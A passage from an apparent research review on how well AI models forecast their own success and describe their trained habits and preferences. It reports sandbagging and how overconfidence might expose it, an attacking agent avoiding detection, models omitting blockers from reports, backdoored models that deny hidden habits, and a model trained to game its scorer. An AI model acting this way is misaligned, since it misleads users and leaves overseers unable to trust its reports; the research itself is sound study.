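The models varied widely in their response to failure. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many contracts as before, and its profit stayed around zero. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had cut its acceptance rate to about half, which was ideal, and its profits rose. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more at the end of the sequence than at the start. Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models, although it was more capable than some of them. No model fully corrected its forecasts. Their average predicted chance of success stayed above 50 per cent, even though the prompt included a statement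 that a failed contract showed they had been overconfident.

The successful models hardly got better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. They earned more because they became choosier, which let them use the ability they already had. In an invented example, an agent can complete five of ten contracts, and it earns a dollar for each success and loses a dollar for each failure. It forecasts a 90 per cent chance of success on four of the contracts it can complete and one it can't, and 70 per cent on the other five. If it accepts every contract above 50 per cent, it takes all ten and earns nothing. If it accepts only the 90 per cent contracts, it completes four, fails one and earns three dollars. Its forecasts are the same in both cases, and they are far too high.

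Barkan and colleagues also checked whether the models' choices fitted their stated chances of success. For each level of earnings, they looked for a threshold in the stated chance that separated the contracts a model accepted from those it declined. These thresholds reproduced nearly all the decisions, which is some evidence that the chances a model states are related to how it behaves.

The thresholds imply that the models were risk-averse. At the threshold, accepting and declining are equally attractive, so if *u* is the value that a model attaches to its total earnings and *p* is the threshold for a model with no earnings yet,

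*p* · *u*(1) + (1 − *p*) · *u*(−1) = *u*(0).

The scale is arbitrary, so we can set *u*(0) to 0 and *u*(1) to 1. If the threshold is 75 per cent, *u*(−1) is −3, so losing a dollar counts three times as much as gaining one. Risk aversion explains why Sonnet 3.5 declined so many more contracts after only a small drop in its stated confidence.

Another possible explanation is that Sonnet 3.5 learned to discount its own probability estimates without changing them. If tasks an agent rates at 75 per cent succeed only half the time, 75 per cent is the right threshold for accepting a contract, even if the agent weighs gains and losses equally. The experiment can't distinguish this from risk aversion, because the calculation treats the stated probabilities as accurate. The prompt also told the models to decline any contract they weren't confident about.

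Barkan and colleagues point out that overconfidence can hinder harmful plans as well as useful work. A model might deliberately score below its ability on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. If it aims for 50 out of 100 but wrongly predicts that it will solve every task it tries, it will make a real attempt at only 50 and might get 35, and a score that low may reveal the sandbagging. An agent carrying out a cyberattack would also benefit from predicting which actions will fail, since a failed action can lead to detection.

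### Forecasts during the work

The third experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs that an agent fixes by reading files, running commands and editing code. One task failed for technical reasons. Each agent could make up to 70 tool calls. Barkan and colleagues asked it to estimate its chance of eventually succeeding after every call, and again after it submitted its fix. In the prompt, they told the agents that they were testing their estimates, not their programming.

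All ten models were overconfident. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of them, became substantially less so as it worked, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the agents got to know the task. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident. Four models, all from OpenAI, told successes from failures significantly better after submission than after their first tool call.

The Sonnet models' discrimination between tasks they would solve and tasks they would fail rose early on, then fell below its starting level. Their confidence at first rose faster on the tasks they would solve, but by the later steps their confidence on the others had largely caught up. For several of the models, some of the gap returned when they reassessed the finished repair.

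Models that reason at length before acting did no better than the others, and some did worse. This matters because the first two experiments had excluded hidden reasoning, and that exclusion could have explained their results.

### Before and after the repair

Kaddour and colleagues tested newer models on harder programming tasks. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, where a typical solution changes about 107 lines across four files. Agents built on the same models estimated the chance of success, either before the work, with access to the program's files, or afterwards, with the finished repair. Some of the agents that reviewed finished repairs were told to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

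| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after a search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after a search for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

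All the averages are far too high. None of the nine combinations in the table did as well as always predicting 50 per cent, which would get a Brier score of 0.25. The best was Claude with the bug search, at 0.26, and the worst was Gemini before the work, at 0.77.

Forecasts made before the work separated successes from failures slightly better than ordinary reviews of the finished repair, even though the reviewers had more information. With only 100 tasks, the differences aren't statistically significant. For Claude, the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.49 to 0.78 before the work and from 0.42 to 0.67 after it. But the earlier forecasts did better for all three models, and Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking repair distracts the reviewer from the task's difficulty.

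One task, for example, was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the agent started, the forecaster gave it a 45 per cent chance of success, noting that it would need to know the exact name of a setting in another program and couldn't look it up. After seeing the repair, the reviewer found the logic sound and put the chance at 82 per cent, but the repair failed.

The reviewers could read the code but not run it, whereas a working programmer would run the tests first. The result therefore shows only how well models check code by reading it, and agents that can test their repairs may do better.

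The optimism doesn't seem to come from models preferring their own work, since both reviewers rated GPT's repairs higher. On 25 tasks, the GPT reviewer gave GPT's repairs 74 per cent on average and Gemini's 51 per cent, while the Gemini reviewer gave GPT's repairs 91 per cent and its own 72 per cent. GPT solved more of the full set of 100 tasks, so both reviewers may have been picking up a real difference in quality while overrating both models' repairs.

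### Doubt that carries no information

Kaddour and colleagues also had forecasters watch the work in progress, and the forecasters became less confident as they saw more of it. Between the first and third quarters of the run, the average estimate fell from 67 to 47 per cent for GPT, from 87 to 67 per cent for Gemini and from 58 to 17 per cent for Claude. Claude's 17 per cent was below its actual success rate.

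Such drops are a poor signal for stopping failing runs early, because confidence fell about as much in runs that went on to succeed. Claude's fell by an average of 46 points in successful runs and 38 in failed ones, so stopping the runs with the steepest drops would, if anything, have stopped too many good ones. Kaddour and colleagues call this "cold feet". Gemini is a partial exception, since its estimates from the halfway point onward somewhat separated successes from failures, with an AUROC of 0.64.

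In Barkan and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the Claude Sonnet models grew more confident as they worked. This may be because Barkan and colleagues' agents judged their own work, while Kaddour and colleagues' forecasters watched another agent and were told to look for signs of confusion. The models and tasks also differed, so the two studies don't show which of these differences mattered.

### What a search for bugs repairs

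Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered its estimates of success for all three models. In one case, an agent tried to add a missing identifier to a library catalogue with a single line of code, but the repair failed. The ordinary reviewer thought the line fitted the existing pattern and gave it an 85 per cent chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs followed the data further, found that another function would still leave the identifier out, and gave it 25 per cent.

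When most repairs fail, lowering the estimates improves calibration even if the reviewer has found no faults. Kaddour and colleagues therefore compared the drop in confidence for good repairs with the drop for bad ones. With GPT, the search lowered confidence by 11 points on good repairs and 12 on bad ones, which is a general increase in pessimism. The drops were 8 and 16 points with Claude, and 5 and 18 with Gemini. The larger drops for bad repairs suggest that Claude and Gemini were finding real faults, although neither difference is statistically significant.

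For GPT, a simple statistical correction reduced the calibration error of the ordinary reviewer's estimates to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the search for bugs. But the corrected estimates had an AUROC of 0.58, so they would mostly lie near 35 per cent and give a user little help deciding which repairs to check. The search also cost more, at 52 cents per repair compared with 23 cents for the ordinary reviewer.

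Asking several models isn't a safe way to predict success. Before starting work, all three put the chance of success on the same side of 50 per cent for 87 of the 100 tasks, but they were right on only 13 per cent of those. When the reviewers looked for bugs, the models agreed on only 44 tasks but were right on 38 per cent of them.

### Difficulty, length and internal signals

An agent can get a fairly high AUROC just by recognizing which tasks are hard. Researchers can remove this cue by having the agent attempt the same task many times and comparing its confidence in the successful and failed attempts. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports this comparison for agents that used a small Qwen model to do household tasks in a text-based simulation. The AUROC of their confidence was between 0.74 and 0.88 across different tasks, but about 0.65 within the same task. At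 the very start of an attempt, the within-task AUROC was no better than chance.

Counting steps predicted success better than the agents' own confidence did, scoring between 0.68 and 0.75 within the same task. Failed attempts tend to run longer, so an agent still looking for the kettle after 30 steps will probably fail, and any observer can predict this by counting the steps.

An agent's activations may hold information about its chances of success that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, predicted success from how the activations changed during a task, and separately from the activations at the moments when the agent chose an action. In command-line, database and Python tasks, both methods predicted success better than methods based on the agent's output. The three models were small, with at most 14 billion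 weights. An outside program read the activations, so the result also doesn't show that the agents could use this information themselves.

Most of these studies use programming, where tests show whether the work succeeded. Data analysis is harder to check. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) describes a supervising agent that read other agents' analyses and estimated how often repeating the analysis with slightly different but reasonable choices would give a more positive conclusion. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.34 with what happened when other agents did the analysis. When the data contained no real effect, which is when an analyst most needs a warning, the correlation fell to 0.18.

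Newer models are still overconfident about their success at tasks. *EmbodiedMonitor* (November 2026) tested eight recent models, including versions of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, as agents that act in a physical setting. Before starting, they generally expected to complete nearly everything. While working, they were too confident about both what they had done and the final result. The bias grew as they went on, perhaps because progress became harder to check. At the start, an agent is usually right to assume that nothing is finished, but later it has to verify that its latest action worked and that it hasn't undone an earlier one.

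All eight models judged their results more accurately after the work than before it, though they still overestimated how well they had done. This differs from what Kaddour and colleagues found with code, so seeing the finished work doesn't always mislead a model. It may help more when success is visible, such as when the task is to put a cup on a table.

### Underrating itself overall

The newest models make the opposite mistake about their general ability. In *LLMs don’t know who they are*, a post presenting quick experimental results, Variengien (2026) asked recent Claude and OpenAI models which model they were, without a system prompt (the developer's opening instructions, which normally include the chatbot's name). The models identified the right family, such as Claude or ChatGPT, but not their tier (Haiku, Sonnet or Opus, for example) or version.

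Variengien also asked models to estimate their score on Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Recent models guessed too low. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates, although Fable 5.2 is one of the two models at the top of the index and Haiku is Anthropic's small, cheap tier.

Variengien then gave the models web access and let them write and run code to test themselves, but their estimates barely changed. The changes came less from their test results than from dates. In most cases, the models worked out when their training text ended and concluded that they must be a model released after that.

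A model can overrate itself on each task and underrate itself overall because it may use different evidence for the two estimates. Suppose a model can complete 60 of 100 programming jobs. When someone asks about its general ability, it relies on what people wrote about earlier models and estimates that it can complete 40. When someone shows it the jobs one at a time, each has a clear description and an obvious plan, so it estimates an 80 per cent chance of success on each. The two estimates are off by 20 points in opposite directions, and the model would detect the conflict only if it compared them.

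A model can also rank high on the index and still fail many tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation sets for its employees. A model that wrongly ranks itself with last year's models could therefore also be wrong when it predicts that it will succeed at its current task.

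Variengien proposes that a model's self-image comes more from text about older models than from its own behaviour, even though it made millions of attempts at very hard tasks during training. The similar scores of Fable and Haiku fit this idea. If the models had learned about themselves from those attempts, the stronger one should have rated itself higher. The changes that followed from the training date also fit, since a model that knows it is new has reason to doubt that descriptions of older models apply to it. *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs & Pre-training Timelines* (Shankar, 2026) relies on a similar assumption when it uses models' answers about the date and their own identity to estimate when companies trained them.

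The models may also guess low because they don't know how far scores on the index have risen since their training text ended. A model could believe it is among the best in the world and still give last year's top score as its own. Asking it to estimate the score of the best current model would test this. If that estimate is also too low, the model's picture of the whole field is out of date, and its low estimate for itself is weak evidence about its self-image.

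Post-training may also have made the models modest. In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) studied remarks such as "I'm just an AI" in eight open models with up to 9 billion weights. These disclaimers became more common when the prompt used the chat template, the standard markers that separate a user's messages from the model's replies. In three of the models, Maczan found a pattern in the activations that controlled how often they appeared. Adding the pattern produced more disclaimers and removing it produced fewer, while a random pattern of the same size had little effect. This shows only that the format of a conversation can change how a model describes itself, because a disclaimer isn't an estimate of a benchmark score and these models are much smaller than Fable. Variengien's question could be repeated with and without the template where developers allow it.

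The proposal also leaves two things unexplained. Old text can't be the only reason the models learned so little from testing themselves, because they could see the results. GPT-4.1 learned similarly little from its failed contracts, which suggests a more general weakness in using one's own track record. And if models applied their predecessors' reputation to individual tasks, they should predict more failures than they do. Their general beliefs about their abilities seem to have little influence on these predictions.

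A more direct test would be to train two copies of the same model on texts that differ only in what they say about the abilities of current AI. If the copies perform equally well but rate themselves differently, the texts caused the difference in ratings.

### Obstacles that agents leave out

An agent that was too optimistic at the start can still tell the user afterwards what went wrong. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that, in two tests, the two new models failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses this problem under the heading "Blocker Deception".

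If a user asks for a summary of three contracts and the agent can open only two, a summary that doesn't mention the third is worse than no summary, because the user will assume it is complete. The agent can avoid this mistake without forecasting or introspection. Its failed attempt to open the file is recorded in its context, unless the task has run so long that the record has dropped out.

The agent may have missed the obstacle, or it may have noticed the obstacle and left it out of the report. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. This suggests that the agent had noticed the obstacles, since instructions can't supply information it lacks, though they might also make it check its record more carefully.

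*Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) separates three abilities. The first is judging whether the available evidence allows the agent to complete the task. The second is acting on that judgement, for example by stopping or asking for help. Some agents recognise a limit but carry on anyway. The third is standing by a sound judgement when a user pushes back, while being willing to revise a bad one.

Training can improve these abilities, but the paper reports only limited gains on tasks the agents weren't trained on. Using only blocked tasks for training can also make agents less useful on tasks they could have completed. An agent that learns to report obstacles on every task is no better at judging its abilities than one that never reports any.

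## Describing its own behaviour and what training taught it

Training gives a model habits as well as abilities. A bank's staff can't easily check what their lending agent says about its own caution, because a habit shows only over many decisions. Researchers get around this by training a specific habit into a model, so they know the right answer when they ask the model about it.

### Teaching a trait without naming it

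Jan Betley and colleagues published the basic experiment in January 2025, in *Tell Me About Yourself*. They fine-tuned models on choices between a safe and a risky option, such as a small guaranteed reward and a 50 per cent chance of a larger one. They trained some models to always choose the risky option, using examples that never labelled it as risky. They then asked the model about its attitude to lotteries in a new conversation. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* quotes an exchange in which it answered "Risk-seeking".

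The model couldn't have copied this description from the fine-tuning examples, because they didn't contain it. It also couldn't have inferred the trait from its earlier choices, because the new conversation didn't include any.

Other models learned to write code with security flaws, and one later said that its code was insecure. A third group learned the game Make Me Say, in which the model steers a person into saying a secret word without using the word or revealing the aim. The researchers then asked which word the model wanted the user to say.

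*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated all three experiments on open models with 9 to 32 billion weights. The models' answers matched the trained behaviour 100 per cent of the time for risk, 82 per cent for insecure code, and 72 and 68 per cent for two secret words.

These scores are high, but the questions gave the models a lot of help. One was "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?", which a model can get right half the time by guessing. Another told the model that it had been fine-tuned to choose between lotteries in a particular way, and asked which way. Someone who doesn't know what a model has learned can't ask such specific questions.

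Betley and colleagues also trained models with a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. The models took risks when the trigger was present and chose safe options otherwise, and the researchers asked them whether they had such a backdoor. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, had much less success with this experiment. Their model learned the conditional behaviour almost perfectly but was worse at reporting the backdoor than the original model, which didn't have one.

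### Random preferences

A model could easily get a one-word trait such as "risk-seeking" right by luck. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, therefore gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini preferences that nobody could guess. They invented 100 decision-makers with names from fiction and myth, each shopping for one kind of thing. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats, and Thor chose between refrigerators.

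Each character cared about five attributes, such as floor area or ceiling height, and the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and +100 for each one. If *o*₁ to *o*₅ are an option's values on the five attributes and *w*₁ to *w*₅ are the character's weights, then the character picks the option with the higher score:

score = *w*₁*o*₁ + *w*₂*o*₂ + … + *w*₅*o*₅

In an invented example with two attributes, Macbeth's weights are −40 for floor area and +80 for ceiling height. Flat A has values of 0.9 and 0.2, so it scores −36 + 16 = −20. Flat B has values of 0.3 and 0.7, so it scores −12 + 56 = 44. Macbeth therefore chooses Flat B, which is smaller but has higher ceilings.

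The models trained on 50 choices by each character and never saw the weights. Plunkett and colleagues then had the models make 5,000 new choices and estimated the weights that best explained those choices. These learned weights had a correlation of 0.84 (GPT-4o) and 0.87 (GPT-4o mini) with the random ones, so the training had worked. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to imagine making another choice as the character and to report only how heavily they weighed each attribute.

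In a second experiment, they fine-tuned the models to report the correct weights for half the characters, then tested them on the other half. In a third, they tested whether this practice in self-report also helped with characters for whom the models had never learned any weights, such as Jean Valjean choosing a breakfast cereal. The table shows the correlation between the weights the models reported and the weights that explained their choices.

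| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Trained preferences, reported by the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Trained preferences, before practice | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Trained preferences, after practice | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Untrained preferences, before practice | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Untrained preferences, after practice | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The first row shows that common sense can't explain the models' reports of their trained preferences, since the original models had common sense too and still couldn't guess the weights. But the reports were far from complete. A correlation of 0.54 means they accounted for about 29 per cent of the variation in the weights, and 0.74 means about 55 per cent. People do about as well as the practised models. The highest correlation Plunkett and colleagues cite for human decision-makers is about 0.80.

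The models can't have learned a character's weights by practising on other characters, because the weights were random. The information must already have been in the models, and practice helped them to express it.

The transfer to untrained preferences is harder to interpret. The model bases Jean Valjean's taste in cereal on its general beliefs about people rather than choosing it at random, so another model with similar beliefs might describe it equally well. Practice may also just have taught the models to use the scale more consistently. Plunkett and colleagues didn't test whether the skill extends beyond choices between options with several attributes.

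One could also object that Macbeth's tastes aren't the model's own. The model may have learned facts about a character from 50 examples, much as a reader would, and then recalled them.

### Two explanations for a correct description

On one account, training changes how a model makes decisions, and the model draws on this changed disposition when someone asks about it. On the other, training pushes the model's activations towards a general concept such as risk, and this affects everything it writes. The model would then choose the risky lottery and use the word "risk" to describe itself for the same reason, so its description would be true even though it hadn't examined itself.

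Wang and colleagues found good evidence for such a push. They trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, in one layer of the open model Gemma 3 12B. Then they recorded what the adapter added to the activations for a training example and for an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. The additions nearly always lay along the same line, so the adapter was in effect adding one fixed pattern, called a steering vector, whatever the text was about.

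When Wang and colleagues trained a steering vector directly, without an adapter, the model described its attitude to risk just as well. They also looked up which words the patterns made more likely. For a model trained to avoid risk, the top ten included "cautious", "lowering" and a Chinese word for reducing.

The same technique worked on a task unrelated to the self. Models that had learned the distances from an unnamed "City 12345" to other cities could name the city. Describing a trained habit may be one case of a wider ability to work out what training examples have in common.

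Bozoukov and colleagues extended the result to insecure code and the word game, where a single steering vector again did about as well as an adapter. The vectors for risk and for insecure code were almost unrelated. The vector from the wrong task produced the right self-description only 10 to 22 per cent of the time, so training hadn't activated a general ability to self-describe.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, suggest that models may learn these links between behaviour and description before fine-tuning. Their earlier training text may already connect unsafe code with remarks about writing dangerous code, so fine-tuning on one would make the other more likely.

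But the steering vectors also fit the first account. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* takes them as a sign that an introspective mechanism is at least partly responsible, because the model describes a state that researchers created by changing its activations. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) says only that the mechanisms may be related.

A vector that represents risk could make the word "risk" more likely without the model recognising anything about its own behaviour, as with the model biased towards the word "love". A useful control is to ask the same model how much risk other people like to take. If the vector affects everything the model says about risk, the model should describe other people as risk-seeking too, whereas self-knowledge should change only its description of itself.

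Plunkett and colleagues' result is hard to explain with a single steering vector, because their models reported 500 unrelated weights. The vector could still depend on the character's name, as Wang and colleagues' vectors for cities depended on the code name. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that training on the choices may also have created a tendency to report the right weights without introspection.

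### When behaviour and description come apart

Some experiments suggest that a model's behaviour and its description of that behaviour do not always change together. They should if the model based its description directly on its dispositions, or if a single influence controlled both, so neither explanation may be complete.

*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) studies emergent misalignment, a side effect of fine-tuning. A model trained on narrow, flawed data, such as wrong answers to trivia questions, may start giving hateful or dangerous answers on other subjects. The researchers produced this effect in three sizes of GPT-4.1, using either 800 wrong trivia answers or 6,000 pieces of insecure code. They then tried to reverse it by training the same models on correct answers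 or secure code.

At each stage they measured how harmful the models' answers to 320 provocative prompts were, whether the models said they would choose harmful options, and how harmful the models rated themselves. All three scores run from 0 to 1 and were close to 0 before fine-tuning. The table gives averages over the three sizes.

| | Harmful answers | Harmful intentions | Self-rating |
|---|---|---|---|
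| After wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| After correct trivia answers | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| After insecure code | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| After secure code | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

The self-ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with actual behaviour across 15 models. But after retraining on correct trivia answers, the models still gave many harmful answers while rating themselves as nearly harmless. Most of the harmful answers came from the two smaller models, as the harmfulness of the full-sized GPT-4.1 fell back to 0.18. A developer who relied on the self-ratings would have thought that the retraining had fixed all three.

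Part of this gap may come from the scoring. Vaugrante and colleagues kept only the most harmful of ten answers to each prompt, so a model that behaves well nine times out of ten can still score badly. They also acknowledge that models trained on harmful data may have learned to describe themselves as harmful, which does not require introspection.

In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026), researchers trained a small Llama model to write recipes without five banned ingredients. Compliance rose from 4 to about 90 per cent, but the model became worse at listing its constraints when asked. Its score on that task fell from 0.48 out of 5 to 0.16 or 0.07, depending on the training method.

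The lower score came from training with rewards, which penalised any mention of a banned ingredient. This made self-report unusually difficult, because a model that has learned never to write "peanuts" will struggle to tell you that peanuts are banned. The paper concludes that the model had trouble listing its constraints on request but hadn't lost all access to them. Still, developers often train models to avoid certain subjects, and those models could have the same difficulty.

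### Training models to disclose their habits

A model may also hold information about its own habits that ordinary questions don't bring out. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B and gave each a known habit, such as downplaying fire risks or mentioning tidal pools in any context. They then trained one adapter that made any of these copies describe its own habit, and added it to models they hadn't used to train it.

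One test used 56 models that had been trained to have hidden habits and to deny them. An AI investigator, allowed ten guesses per model, found the habit 59 per cent of the time with the adapter and 53 per cent with the next best tool. With the adapter, 50 of the 56 models described their habit correctly at least once.

Shenoy and colleagues also tested smaller Qwen models with habits similar to those in the adapter's training. With the adapter, the share of correct descriptions rose from 38 per cent in the smallest model to 77 per cent in the largest, with 14 billion weights. Without it, the share stayed below 10 per cent at every size. The near-perfect answers about risk look less impressive next to the results without the adapter. Much of the difference is probably due to the questions, because Shenoy and colleagues asked open ones, such as whether the model had any unusual characteristics,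 and didn't mention the subject of the habit.

The adapter also made mistakes. In another test, some models deliberately performed below their ability. The adapter reported this kind of behaviour in 33 per cent of their answers, and in 16 per cent of the answers from models that didn't do it.

Another model had learned dozens of habits that all served one hidden goal: to get high scores from the automatic scorer used in training. With the adapter, it admitted to 16 of 52 habits, compared with 2 without it, but it never mentioned the goal and apparently could not say why it had the habits.

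*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) attributes such successes to simple traces that fine-tuning leaves in the activations. An adapter that turns these traces into words is useful for inspecting models, but it is debatable whether its descriptions are self-knowledge. The original model can't produce them, and the adapter needed hundreds of labelled examples to learn how.

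### Can another model predict it just as well?

The cross-prediction test compares a model with a well-informed outsider, which none of these experiments does. Researchers record how model A responds to many prompts and fine-tune both A and a second model, B, on those records. Both then predict A's responses to new prompts. If A has no private information, B should predict as well as A, and a more capable B might do better.

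Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, ran this test on GPT and Llama models. They asked about a property of the response, such as its second letter or whether it favoured the more ethical option, because A could predict the whole response by simply answering the prompt. If A would complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji", the correct prediction for the second letter is "u". The models couldn't write out any reasoning first.

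After training, Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4o was also better than Llama at predicting GPT-4o's behaviour, with 49.4 per cent accuracy against Llama's 36.6 per cent. With more data, GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35 per cent.

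Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 responses from Claude, with no questions about GPT-4o itself. For prompts where its behaviour had changed, GPT-4o's predictions of its own behaviour matched the new behaviour 35 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 22 per cent, so it can't simply have memorised what it used to do.

They suggest that the model simulates itself, starting to work out its answer internally and then extracting the second letter instead of writing the answer. This would explain why the models did no better than always giving the most common answer when predicting features of longer outputs, such as the main character's name in a story they would write or the tone of a film review. A 500-word story is too long to compute internally before writing the first word.

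The models also had no advantage in predicting whether they would abandon an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5 per cent accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5 per cent. The trained models were no better at coordinating with copies of themselves either.

### The replies by Song and colleagues

In their study of language, Song and colleagues argue that a fair test compares how well a model predicts itself with how well a similar model predicts it. Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways, so Llama may predict its own behaviour better than GPT-4o does merely because the predictor and the model it predicts have the same habits. The best comparison is a nearly identical model, such as one with the same design and training data but different random starting weights.

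They tested 21 open models on grammar and on predicting words, where a model's real preference is measurable. For two sentences that differ in one detail, the direct measure is

Δ = log *P*(first sentence) − log *P*(second sentence)

where *P* is the probability that the model gives the sentence. A positive value means that it prefers the first. The researchers also asked each model in words which sentence was better, and compared the answers with its own probabilities and with those of every other model.

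A model's answers agreed more with the probabilities of similar models than with those of very different ones, but they agreed with its own probabilities no more than similarity alone would predict. Even within a single model, the correlation between answers and probabilities was weak, never above 0.25 for grammar. A model's answers about a sentence and its probability of writing that sentence seem to depend on partly different knowledge.

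The two studies are compatible, because these models had no training in self-prediction and Binder and colleagues also found little self-knowledge before such training. Repeating the cross-prediction test with a model very similar to Llama as the outside predictor would show how much of Llama's advantage comes from similarity.

The later paper by Song and colleagues, on what privileged access requires, cites Binder and colleagues' result as evidence of such access. But the result doesn't seem to meet the later paper's own definition of introspection, because an outsider can give the model the prompt and read the second letter of its response. This takes no more computation than asking for a prediction and is almost always right. Binder and colleagues concede that their tasks have no practical use for this reason. A prediction becomes valuable when running the model would be slow or dangerous,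 but those cases are mostly long tasks, on which the models failed to predict their own behaviour.

### Knowledge of AI in general

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, studied behaviour that matters more in practice. They ran 12 versions of models from six companies and research groups through nine evaluations, including tests of bias, lying under pressure and misuse of tools. In the sycophancy test, for example, they measured how often a model gave up a correct answer in each school or university subject when a user objected. The model then had to predict these rates. A good self-report would identify the subjects in which the model gives way most often.

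The table shows the average correlation between predicted and actual rates.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on AI agents in general, from the same description | 0.16 |
| The model on itself, with a record of its past behaviour | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 as an outside analyst, with the same record | 0.28 |
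| The model on itself, with the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on AI agents in general, with the exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, with the exact test questions | 0.35 |
| How the other models actually behaved | 0.53 |

The predictions improved with more information, but not from asking a model about itself. When models were given the exact questions, each model's answers matched its own behaviour (0.27) hardly better than they matched the other models' behaviour (0.25). The largest models were no more accurate about themselves than the small ones. The models did behave differently from one another, particularly when acting as agents, so each had distinctive behaviour to report.

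Asking models about "you" rather than AI agents in general did lower their predicted rates of harmful behaviour, by about 15 percentage points. Llama 3.3 70B wrongly predicted that it would never give up a correct answer in any subject. Blandfort and Pawar therefore advise evaluators who can't measure a model's behaviour to ask it what a capable AI agent would do.

The earlier experiments tested something different, which may explain why their results seem to conflict with these. Betley and colleagues and Vaugrante and colleagues made large changes to a model and checked whether its self-description changed too. Blandfort and Pawar looked for smaller differences in behaviour between situations, in models not altered for the experiment. A model's self-description may reflect a large change in its behaviour without reflecting these smaller differences.

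The difference from Binder and colleagues' results may come from the information each task requires. A single answer forms in the activations while the model reads the prompt, so the model can use it, but a rate over hundreds of prompts isn't present anywhere in the model at any one moment. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that training can teach the model such a rate only as a fact to look up.

Fine-tuning four models on records of their own behaviour taught them to predict what was in the records, but it also changed how they behaved. Suppose the records show that a model gives way 30 per cent of the time. The model learns to predict 30 per cent, but after the training it gives way only 20 per cent of the time, so its prediction describes its old behaviour. The training also didn't improve the models' predictions about other kinds of behaviour.

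More recent models may be better at some kinds of self-description. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-5 reported how it weighed the factors in a decision about as well as people do, while GPT-4o couldn't. But Plunkett and colleagues had moderate success with GPT-4o, so the result may depend on the kind of decision or how the model is asked.

### Learning under way and training to come

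In all these experiments, the models had finished learning before they were questioned, so the results don't show whether a model can tell what it is learning during a conversation. Some models became choosier about contracts after a few failures, but an agent can adjust its behaviour without being able to say that it has changed or what changed it. To test this, researchers could show a model a series of examples that shift its choices, then ask it how they have shifted. They could also give the same conversation to a second model as an outside observer.

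The experiments also did not test whether a model can predict the effect of further training. After GPT-4o was trained on Claude's responses, its predictions changed along with its behaviour, but nobody had asked it beforehand how that training would change it. Emergent misalignment would make a good test. Researchers could show GPT-4.1 the 800 wrong trivia answers and ask how a copy trained on them would respond to a request for dangerous advice, then train the copy and compare. They would also have to ask other models the same question, since a model that has read about emergent misalignment could give the right answer without knowing anything about itself.

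## Reporting its own preferences

When researchers trained decision weights into GPT-4o, they could compare its self-reports with the choices they had taught it. But nobody sets most of a model's preferences this way. If an office agent says it would rather draft invitations than reconcile spreadsheets, a tester has to find out what it prefers before checking whether the report is accurate.

Studies often conflate whether a model has stable preferences with whether it reports them correctly. A preference is stable if the model keeps making the same choice when the order or wording of the options changes. An agent that picks invitations over spreadsheets nine times out of ten but says it prefers spreadsheets has a stable preference and reports it incorrectly. If an agent picks at random, the only accurate report it can give is that it has no preference.

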